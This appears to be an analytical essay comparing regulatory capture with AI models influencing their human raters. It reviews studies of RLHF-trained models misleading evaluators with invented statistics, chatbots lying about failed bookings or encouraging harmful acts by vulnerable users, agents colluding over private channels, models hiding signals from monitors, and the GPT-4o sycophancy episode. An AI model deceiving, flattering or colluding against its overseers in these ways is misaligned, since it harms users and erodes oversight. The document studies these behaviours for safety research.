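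One critic objected that people had been losing power to bureaucracies and corporations long before AI, and had benefited from these institutions even though they were never served very faithfully by them. The critic and the paper's defenders still agreed on much of what restrains a firm. It can do only what people can think of and are willing to carry out. Its directors are human, its employees can report it, and the law gives them reason to worry about blatant offences. The critic thought that if the last of these restraints disappeared, this long loss of power would end in the familiar problem of AI systems that don't share human goals.

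The main argument that raters are harder to protect is that a firm has to capture a regulator through its own people, while a model can influence raters without anyone's cooperation. How much this matters depends on how those people restrain the firm and whether AI developers have a substitute for each restraint.

Suppose a scheme needs ten employees, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing to take part. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose ten copies of one model do the work, and training had a 10% chance of producing a model that refuses. Either all the copies refuse or none do, so the chance of any refusal is only 10%. (Real copies vary more than this, because they see different prompts and their answers contain some randomness.) The same uniformity can also help. If a developer succeeds in training a model to refuse, every copy refuses,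 which no employer can achieve with a workforce.

Employees can leak, which makes a large conspiracy inside a firm hard to keep quiet. A model has no colleagues with separate loyalties, but its developer can record everything it writes, which no state can do with a firm. These records partly replace leaks. They are less useful when training has made misleading answers more frequent, because there may be no plan to record. Similarly, employees who sincerely believe a false claim about their firm's product have nothing to leak.

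Matching testimony is weaker evidence when it comes from copies of the same model. If two employees separately tell investigators the same story, that is some evidence for it, but two copies of a model may give the same false answer simply because they are the same model.

An unhappy employee can quit and tell a regulator or a newspaper what she knows. Firms therefore have to keep enough of their staff happy. A model can't resign in protest, so any decision to withdraw it rests with its developer.

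A firm's lobbyists can use only the strategies that somebody thinks of, and this limit may be the hardest to replace. Training can reinforce a way of winning raters' approval even if nobody, including the model, thought of it. Developers can examine successful answers afterwards to work out why raters liked them, but this gets harder as the answers become harder to follow.

A firm's employees probably do less to prevent ordinary capture than this argument suggests. Most of the channels economists describe, such as later industry jobs for regulators and a shared outlook, don't require anyone to do anything shocking. In Gujarat, people staffed the factories, the audit firms and the pollution board, and false reports were still routine. Employees seem more likely to stop a serious crime than a slow drift in standards. If so, their absence from AI systems matters most for severe deception by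 very capable models, and much less for a chatbot that gradually leads its raters to prefer confident answers.

The regulator's side also has human members. A human rater can complain about instructions, refuse an assignment or quit. A developer that replaces her with an AI grader also loses a source of independent objection. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about whole societies, but it seems to apply to rating AI systems too.

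### Copies as witnesses and accomplices

People who are more hopeful about protecting raters have a good reply about testimony: a developer can question many copies of a model separately. If the model admits a particular fault in 1 in 100 answers, and the answers vary independently, asking 300 copies gives a 95% chance of at least one admission. Copies that invent details may also contradict one another. But a model may admit to faults it doesn't have, so the developer still has to check the answers, and asking more copies won't help if the model never admits the fault.

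Several copies might instead work together against the developer. Some people find this likely because copies have so much in common. Others point out that secret coordination is difficult for anyone. Someone planning a military coup, for example, has to recruit soldiers who can see that he is breaking his promises and may wonder whether he will keep his promises to them.

*Colosseum* (2026), an audit of collusion between AI agents, offers some evidence. In one test, the researchers gave two agents ordinary instructions and a private channel, and compared the results with a control in which all the agents used one public channel. The pair gained an advantage over the control in 57.89% of the models, and in 78.95% when the researchers prompted the agents to collude.

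The unprompted result is weaker than it looks, because it counted any advantage above zero. The percentages correspond to 11 and 15 models out of 19. If a private channel made no difference, and small gains and losses were equally likely, 11 or more of 19 models would show a gain about a third of the time. A judge's collusion score rose by at least one point in 78.95% of models with prompting, but in only 10.53% without it. *Colosseum* interprets the unprompted pattern as hidden collusion, but many of the small gains may not have been collusion.

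The prompted result is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that many models can collude when something leads them to. The audit didn't test a model with its grader, so it doesn't show that graders will collude with the models they score, but it gives developers a reason to prevent private communication between the two.

### Whether the checkers can keep up

Critics of the hopeful reading often argue that some AI system will eventually be capable enough to escape human control. One reply is that the capability needed to escape keeps rising, because people get better at controlling AI systems with experience and can use some systems to restrain others. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers carrying swords and crossbows. A modern soldier has far better weapons but can't conquer a country alone, because other people have them too.

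The critics doubt that human skill will improve as fast as AI does. They put more weight on help from AI, but say that nobody yet knows how to make it reliable enough. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, expects one of two extremes. He thinks people who have fairly trustworthy AI systems will use them to build better ones and to reverse most earlier manipulation, such as feeds that maximise clicks, while people who can no longer reverse it will lose nearly all control.

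The worried accounts also assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A long pause or a technical plateau would give people who check AI systems time to catch up, but it would not by itself repair ratings that models had already distorted.

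Even people who take trial and error seriously can doubt how much it can achieve. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* starts with a fairly powerful AI system that accepts correction in situations resembling its training, and examines whether careful iteration could produce one that accepts correction everywhere. Its author thinks the question is worth exploring, but that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

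The hopeful and worried readings disagree about several questions that evidence could help to settle:

- When training removes the faults that raters notice, how many of them has it fixed and how many has it only hidden?
- Do raters' mistakes cancel out, or do they cluster on the kinds of answers that training makes more frequent?
- If a model has a fault that its raters miss, will some of its copies reveal it under separate questioning?
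- Will an AI grader side with the model it scores without anyone prompting it to, and does this become more likely when the two are closely related?
- Do serious faults show up first in weaker models, while developers can still correct them?
- As models become more capable, can the people and systems that check them keep an advantage in time, information or skill?

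## Speed and reach: influence in every rated answer

Regulatory capture usually takes years, which gives legislators, courts and newspapers time to notice. Training can change a model in days, so critics worry that the model will get better at winning approval before anyone improves the raters' judgement.

Reach matters as much as speed. A firm has to win over particular officials, but a reward model learns the habits of all its raters at once and applies them to every answer the language model writes in training. If raters tend to believe answers that quote statistics, the reward model will give high scores to thousands of such answers that no rater reads. Training may therefore have fitted the language model to the raters' weaknesses before they see the finished model's work.

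### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the second, it writes a program, which counts as correct only if it passes all the tests supplied with the problem (34 on average).

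They trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) on three rewards:

- For the questions, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments.
- Also for the questions, a general reward model imitated the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers.
- For the programs, there were too few human ratings to fit a reward model. A pilot had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

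Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge answers from before and after this training. They hired 35 evaluators for the questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positive rate, before and after | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after |
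|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. Approval rose by only 6 points in that case, while the false positive rate rose by 24, so evaluators were probably also rejecting more correct answers. Training seems to have made the answers harder to judge as well as more persuasive.

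Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the model supported them with more convincing invented statistics and more carefully selected quotations. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

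Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also used several of the protections that worked in Gujarat. They assigned the problems at random, hid which version had produced each answer and paid more for correct judgements. These protections give raters a reason to be accurate, but they don't help a rater with three minutes to check a long passage.

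Wen and colleagues ran a control in which the reward was true correctness, and showed evaluators a random 160 of the original 250 items. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or declined, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. So the rise in misleading answers seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from training itself.

They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Being able to inspect this activity is one reason developers look stronger than states. The method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. This may be because their model had no hidden knowledge to find, since training had simply favoured programs that passed easy tests.

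### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. The reward models were never given the story that a question was about. The language model was given only the first part of the story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the answer. The language model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not tell whether it had, so training mainly rewarded answers that sounded plausible.

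Using the original code and the general reward, Chandna and colleagues again found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model also gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they withheld the story again but kept the newer model and new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text accounts for most of the difference in accuracy, but the original pattern also depended on the older model or its prompts.

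Wen and colleagues replied that they limited information by design, since real raters can't read everything either. Many raters can't, and might approve a summary of a report they have never opened. But the original paper presented its method as standard RLHF without mentioning these limits, and a developer would normally let the reward model see the text. The question-answering result is therefore evidence of what happens when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it is weak evidence of how often that occurs in ordinary training.

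The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They found smaller faults in the programming task, where the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has shown how much of the programming result would remain if these faults were fixed. Chandna and colleagues do not doubt the general danger, and Carroll also co-led the experiment on simulated users described below.

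Some later evidence is consistent with the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark about selling products, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). But this result concerns how the model wrote, so it doesn't show that evaluators accepted more false answers.

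### Why more raters may not help

Asking several people and taking the majority view is an obvious way to correct individual mistakes. Whether it works depends on how often each of them is wrong. Suppose five raters judge independently, and each accepts any given wrong answer with probability p. The chance that at least three accept it is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Wen and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 41% before training with the task-specific reward and 65.1% after. At the first rate, a majority of five independent raters would accept a wrong answer 33% of the time, less often than a single rater. At the second, the majority would accept it 77% of the time, more often than a single rater. With a panel of 25, the figures would be 18% and 94%. Once each rater is more likely than not to believe a wrong answer, adding raters makes the panel more likely to accept it.

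This calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally convincing and that raters' errors are independent. The programming study casts doubt on the second assumption. Evaluators' ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with true correctness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. If two evaluators agreed only because both were responding to whether the program worked, their ratings would have a correlation of about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The real figure is much higher, so they must also have shared other reasons for accepting a program, such as a habit of trying the same simple inputs.

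If all five raters always gave the same verdict, the majority would accept wrong answers as often as one person does, 41% of the time before training and 65% after it. Shared errors therefore reduce a panel's benefit when raters are mostly right and its harm when they are mostly wrong. Real panels probably fall between fully independent and identical verdicts, and training makes the panel worse in both of those cases.

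A developer could instead accept an answer only if all five raters approve. If raters err independently and each approves a wrong answer with probability p = 0.651, only 12% of wrong answers would pass. But if each rater approves a correct answer 80% of the time, the rule would also reject two-thirds of correct answers. It would be better to give one rater something the others lack, such as an hour with the passage instead of three minutes.

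### Users who reward the wrong thing

Many developers also learn from their users, who can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings are free and plentiful, which extends the model's reach well beyond a pool of paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what training on such ratings might do. Partly for ethical reasons, they had another language model play the users and rate the answers. They then trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

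The chatbot had been through safety training and at first behaved acceptably in most settings, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked it to book a trip with a tool that always returned an error. They couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned it, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone rated the chatbot well for supporting them, and it learned to encourage them.

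The researchers chose settings in which users rewarded bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It does show that safety training did little to prevent bad behaviour once it was rewarded. The result also held for other models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else ordinary advice. It could tell them apart because their background descriptions differed, for example by suggesting that a person was gullible or depended on the chatbot. Averaging ratings across users does not prevent this, because a model that treats the two groups differently scores better than one that treats everybody well.

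A firm also adjusts its approach to each official, but a person has to make the adjustment. Here the model learned to do so through training on many conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are less exposed, because a model usually has no information about the person who will score its answer and can learn only what works on raters in general. Raters lose that protection when they chat with the model before scoring it, since the conversation reveals something about them.

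Two remedies had mixed results. The first added standard safety data to each round of training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on public safety benchmarks. A developer relying on those benchmarks would have believed the problem was shrinking.

The second remedy, having another AI system remove harmful conversations before training, often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot more often steered users away from booking at all. Travellers discover a false confirmation when they reach the airport, but they may never recognise advice to stay at home as a fault. As with the software executive's error messages, the correction replaced a visible fault with a subtler one.

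Reading the model's reasoning could have given some warning. When Williams and colleagues had the model reason in a hidden scratchpad, its reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their supposed benefit. It rarely included a harmful motive without that justification. But such reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, so a developer couldn't rely on it alone.

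Misbehaviour toward 2% of users is common enough that an auditor is likely to encounter it in a modest sample. If a developer reads 150 random conversations, there is a 95% chance that at least one involves a vulnerable user. But the sample has to come from real use. In the 2% experiment, the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not change, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. The auditor also has to recognise the harm, and the AI judges in this experiment were much better at recognising open encouragement of drug use than gentle discouragement from booking a flight.

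### GPT-4o in April 2025

Training on user feedback went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The release began on 24 April and was complete the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

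OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how this happened. The update combined a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

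Most of the checks before release gave no warning:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good.
- A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version.
- None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- Some of the experts who tried the model thought that its behaviour felt "slightly" off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

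OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The trial could not have been an independent check on this fault, because it measured whether users were pleased, and the thumbs-up reward had trained the model to please them.

OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, whereas Gujarat's pollution board took about nineteen years to change who chose its auditors.

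People on both sides can use this case. The fault passed almost every test and reached a huge number of users within two days. But the same central control that spread it also let OpenAI withdraw it for everyone at once, and no state can restore an industry to an earlier condition that way. User feedback had skewed the training, but when people looked at it differently, it helped them discover the fault, as did OpenAI's own monitoring.

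OpenAI was probably able to repair the fault quickly partly because the change was sudden and large enough for people to notice, and because it had a recent version to return to. A slower fault could be more dangerous. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the same change had arrived in five small steps, each version would have seemed much like the last, and it would have been less obvious which one to restore.

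It is also unclear from this case whether the raters changed. Users may already have liked being agreed with, a preference the update exploited. How much a rollback can undo depends on a separate question, whether a chatbot can change its users in a lasting way.

### A race between drift and correction

The simple model below, which uses invented numbers, helps show when correction keeps up. A round is one cycle of rating and training, and the error is the rise in raters' false positive rate since the start, in percentage points. Suppose the error grows by r points a round, and every k rounds the developer brings in outside information that removes a fraction d of the error.

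Let P be the error just before a correction. The correction leaves (1 − d)P, and the next k rounds add rk. The peaks stop changing when

P = (1 − d)P + rk, which gives P = rk/d.

If the raters' error grows by 2 points a round and the developer removes half of it every five rounds, the peak settles at 2 × 5 / 0.5 = 20 points. Each correction reduces the error to 10, and it then climbs back to 20. If the error grows twice as fast, the peak settles at 40, and the developer can bring it back to 20 by correcting twice as often. On this hopeful reading, faster influence makes raters less accurate, but their error stays bounded as long as each correction removes the same share of it.

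That condition may fail because the people who check the ratings may miss more wrong answers as the answers become more convincing. Developers usually find faults by looking at a few examples, but Wen and colleagues note that convincing errors can mislead developers too. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many safety methods assume human input improves a model's behaviour. If each round of input instead pushes the model toward agreement, more oversight could make the problem worse.

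So let correction weaken as the error grows, with d = 0.5 − 0.01 × error. At an error of 10 points a correction removes 40% of it, and at 30 points only 20%. If r stays at 2, each peak P leads to a next peak of

0.5P + 0.01P² + 2k.

With a correction every three rounds, the peaks stop changing when P² − 50P + 600 = 0, which has the solutions 20 and 30. If the error starts at zero, its peaks approach 20 and stay there. But if one bad update pushes a peak above 30, the same corrections can no longer bring it back down.

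With a correction every four rounds, the equation becomes P² − 50P + 800 = 0, which has no real solution, so the peaks never settle and the error in the formula grows without limit. In practice, corrections would remove nothing once the error reached 50 points. The error would then rise by 8 points every four rounds until raters accepted every wrong answer.

| Peak before the correction | Correction every three rounds | Correction every four rounds |
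|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 8 |
| 5th | 14 | 21 |
| 10th | 17 | 30 |
| 15th | 19 | 43 |

In this model, the error settles only if it grows by no more than 6.25 points between corrections. A developer just below that limit would have trouble distinguishing their situation from that of one just above it. When corrections come every four rounds, the error's peaks at first rise by less and less, from 4.6 points between the first two to about 1.8 around the seventh. An observer might conclude that the error was levelling off, but its growth then speeds up again.

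One way to stay below the limit is to correct more often. The other is to keep d from falling by using checks that don't become less reliable as the model becomes more convincing, such as running a program on new inputs or asking whether a patient was harmed. A second panel of hurried raters would become less reliable, just as the first did. If every correction removed half of the error, whatever its size, correcting every four rounds would hold the peak at 16.

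The model assumes that the error grows steadily, although training might soon exhaust the easy ways of fooling raters. It also treats the raters as passive, when people often become more suspicious after learning that an answer has fooled them. Both effects would help the developer. But the model also makes an assumption in the developer's favor, that corrections happen on schedule whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

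### Measuring the numbers

No published study seems to have measured r, k and d together. Wen and colleagues compared the beginning and end of training, not successive rounds, and the faults in their setup make even the total change hard to use. The GPT-4o case gives a rough time for one repair, but OpenAI's posts don't report how often users approved bad answers before or after it.

A developer could measure r by saving the model after each round and giving its wrong answers to raters who don't know which version wrote them. The answers must come from tasks where somebody can establish the truth independently. Testing with new raters would show how much better the model has become at fooling people. To find out whether the raters have changed, the developer would also have to give the same set of old answers to both experienced and new raters.

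Small drifts are hard to detect. If raters accept about 40% of wrong answers, reliably detecting a rise of 2 points takes roughly 9,400 independent judgements of wrong answers for each version. With 250 judgements per version, a developer would reliably notice only rises of about 12 points or more. Comparing versions several rounds apart would therefore make sense, although the error would keep growing in the meantime.

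The value of k should come from records of real faults and include the time before anyone noticed them. Counting only from the first complaint would make correction look faster than it is. To estimate d, the developer could repeat the same blind test before and after a correction, using new questions so that the correction can't succeed just by covering the old ones.

The most important question is how d changes as the error grows, because that determines whether the error settles at all. Developers could study this safely by training several small models to mislead raters to different degrees, then asking a team that doesn't know what was done to correct each one. If the team removes about the same share of the error every time, fast influence is manageable. If it removes much less from the most misleading models, developers have to correct early, before the error grows large enough that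 their own checks begin to fail.

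## Whether AI systems invest in changing raters as firms invest in regulators

A firm can afford to lose money for years on influencing a regulator if it expects friendlier treatment later. A state can't decide how far ahead a firm's managers look, but a developer has to decide this for a model, because any training method that adds up rewards needs a point at which to stop adding.

### Why ordinary RLHF doesn't reward patience

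An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up reward. In ordinary RLHF, an episode is one answer or one conversation, and it ends at the rating. If an answer makes a rater more lenient next month, that adds nothing to the answer's own reward. Her leniency may raise the scores of the answers she reads then, but training credits those later answers.

Suppose a plain answer earns 5 points. An investing answer earns only 4, but it changes the rater so that she gives 3 extra points to whatever she reads in the next round. If the model gives a plain answer in the second round either way, the scores are:

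| First answer | Round one | Round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Investing | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The investing answer scores 4 against 5 in the first round, so training that treats each round as a separate episode makes it rarer. Over both rounds it scores 12 against 10, so training that adds up the rounds makes it more common. Many methods also multiply later rewards by a discount γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The investing answer then gains 3γ − 1 overall, so it comes out ahead if γ is above 1/3. Ordinary RLHF in effect sets γ to 0 for everything after the rating.

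The result changes if the rater has acquired a taste for investing answers and gives the 3 extra points only to them. In round two an investing answer then earns 7 and a plain one 5, so training favours the investing answer even when it scores each round separately, and the system needs no patience to exploit the rater's new taste. But nothing rewarded the investing answer in round one, so it would have to appear by chance or for some other reason.

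A short horizon also gives an AI system no incentive to keep raters as they are. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them.

### How the long run can return

Krueger and colleagues studied systems that change their own inputs. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by turning its audience into people whose clicks are easier to predict. They note that a system trained on human feedback could likewise gain by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Such an incentive can exist without affecting what the system learns if training never connects the early action with the later gain. They call this a hidden incentive, and they tested whether changing the training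 method could reveal it.

One of their tests closely resembles the two-round example. At each step a simple program either defects or cooperates, and if it cooperates it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. They set γ to 0, so the program should learn to defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did.

They then added selection by training several programs side by side and, at regular intervals, replacing the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. The rewards stayed the same, but in large populations the programs often learned to cooperate. Selection favours a program that always cooperates because it earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5, even though defecting is the better choice at each step.

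Choosing between versions of a chatbot could have the same effect, though this is an inference. Suppose two versions each serve a separate group of users for two rounds. The version that always gives plain answers scores 5 and 5, and the one that always gives investing answers scores 4 and 7. The second version scores higher in the latest round and in total, although nobody trained it to give up early ratings for later ones. Developers do choose versions partly by how users respond, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

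Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to rotate the programs among copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefits the next program to arrive. If the developer swaps the two groups of users after round one, the plain version meets the softened users and scores 8, while the investing version meets users who haven't been softened and scores 4. In the simple tests, rotation reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, although it remained as high as 20% in one setting. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where selection had made users' interests drift faster. The simulation assumed that articles change their readers, so it can't show how strongly real articles do.

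Repeated training on live feedback might also reward influence without anyone extending the episode. A model often changes only a little between rounds, so the version that receives friendly ratings behaves much like the earlier version that made users friendly, and training may reinforce the behaviour they share. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a program that estimated the value of each action, with γ at 0 and no selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time because its current choice usually matched its previous one, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the benefits of earlier cooperation.

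Pairwise comparisons give some protection here. A rater who has become more generous to every answer will still make the same choice between two of them, so her generosity does not affect the reward model. Thumbs-up ratings lack this protection, and neither method protects against a change in which kinds of answer she prefers.

Long tasks lengthen the episode. If an agent works on a project for a week and its supervisor scores the result, everything it tells her that week is part of one episode. An early report that lowers her expectations can raise the final score, and training will then reinforce such reports.

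*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a few extra steps change which policy scores highest. An AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob judges it by his original views, but it converts him, and each later exposure scores 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so from three steps on, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

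They also prove a more general result for simple settings in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back. If the changed person gives a higher long-run average reward, changing them is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

Memory of individual users could join many conversations into something like one long task. Memory alone doesn't reward a model for influencing a user. But a developer who rewards the model when a user returns next month is rewarding this month's conversation for the user's later behaviour, and memory helps the model treat that user consistently in the meantime. This too is an inference, since neither group of researchers tested chatbots that remember their users.

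### Training that looks only one step ahead

Developers who want models to carry out long projects can't end every episode after one answer. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions for their immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to plan, but it gains only from plans whose value the overseer can foresee.

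They compared the two methods in three artificial settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The first reward checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training produced tests so simple that a bad program could pass. MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on tests that the researchers had held back.
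- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, so that it described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never objected. Under MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.
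- On a small grid, a program had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. With a long horizon it learned to block the camera and push in two. With MONA it pushed in one.

The first two settings had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement in training. The results show that a shorter horizon can remove this kind of cheating even when the overseer can't detect it, but not how often the cheating would arise in ordinary products.

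Using MONA means giving up some performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would not have approved it in advance, and a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose mistakes they think do limited harm and can usually be detected.

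MONA may reduce performance more when the overseer is imperfect. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used published data from a neural-network version of the camera task to confirm that systems given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and those trained with MONA never did. He then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. His best run showed no cheating, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. That run was trained for 1,536 steps and the original for about a million, so much of the gap may come from too little training. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence, because a program that rarely completes the task has hardly begun to learn shortcuts.

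For raters, the more important limit is that MONA still rewards a model for swaying whoever approves its current step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the method removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but not the current approval, and they say it can't solve sycophancy. A firm under similar rules would still have reason to impress a regulator at today's hearing, though not to cultivate her for ten years.

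The protection also depends on how the overseer forms her forecast. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The model quickly learned to signal nationality to that copy, so the cheating returned.

### Influence that pays immediately

An answer can change a rater as she reads it, before she scores it. Carroll and colleagues point out that raters in RLHF usually judge an answer after reading it, which gives a model an incentive to win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. This incentive exists however short the horizon over which the model is optimised.

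A short horizon can even make influence worse. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. They conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes every incentive to influence people.

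*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence that an AI system can change people without any plan to. The researchers first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each of 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

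They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

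Participants also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In terms of the two-round example, flattery therefore loses nothing in the first round. Training on the present rating alone will reinforce it, and any lasting change in the person is a side effect. Participants who believed a person had written the reply rated it more highly, but flattery affected people's view of the dispute about equally whether they thought the source was a person or an AI.

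The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than from flattery making them more self-righteous. Cheng and colleagues also measured the effects right after a single exchange, so they can't show how long the effects last.

The participants were users judging their own conflicts, while a paid rater usually judges answers to other people's questions. She has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but she may read hundreds of answers a week, so even a much weaker effect could build up. The experiments also didn't test whether flattery changes how people score other answers.

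Research shows that the preferences raters express are not fixed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that researchers could change which behaviour raters said they preferred by changing the rating interface and the raters' training, while the underlying reward stayed the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may also change what paid raters reward, and that shared conditions could push many of them in the same direction. It presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't measure the effect. Neither paper establishes how months of reading a model's answers would affect raters' preferences.

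### Which of a rater's preferences should count

Even a developer who could measure such a change would have to decide whether it was bad. Carroll and colleagues use θ (theta) to stand for everything about a person that affects her judgement, including her beliefs, tastes and mood. The reward for an action in a given situation is R_θ, and a system's total score is the sum of R_θ over all its steps. If θ changes between steps, somebody has to choose which θ to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find a flaw in each.

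| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at each step | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| The person as she is at the end | Ignores everything she wanted before |
| The person as she was at the start | Can lock in early views that she would have outgrown |
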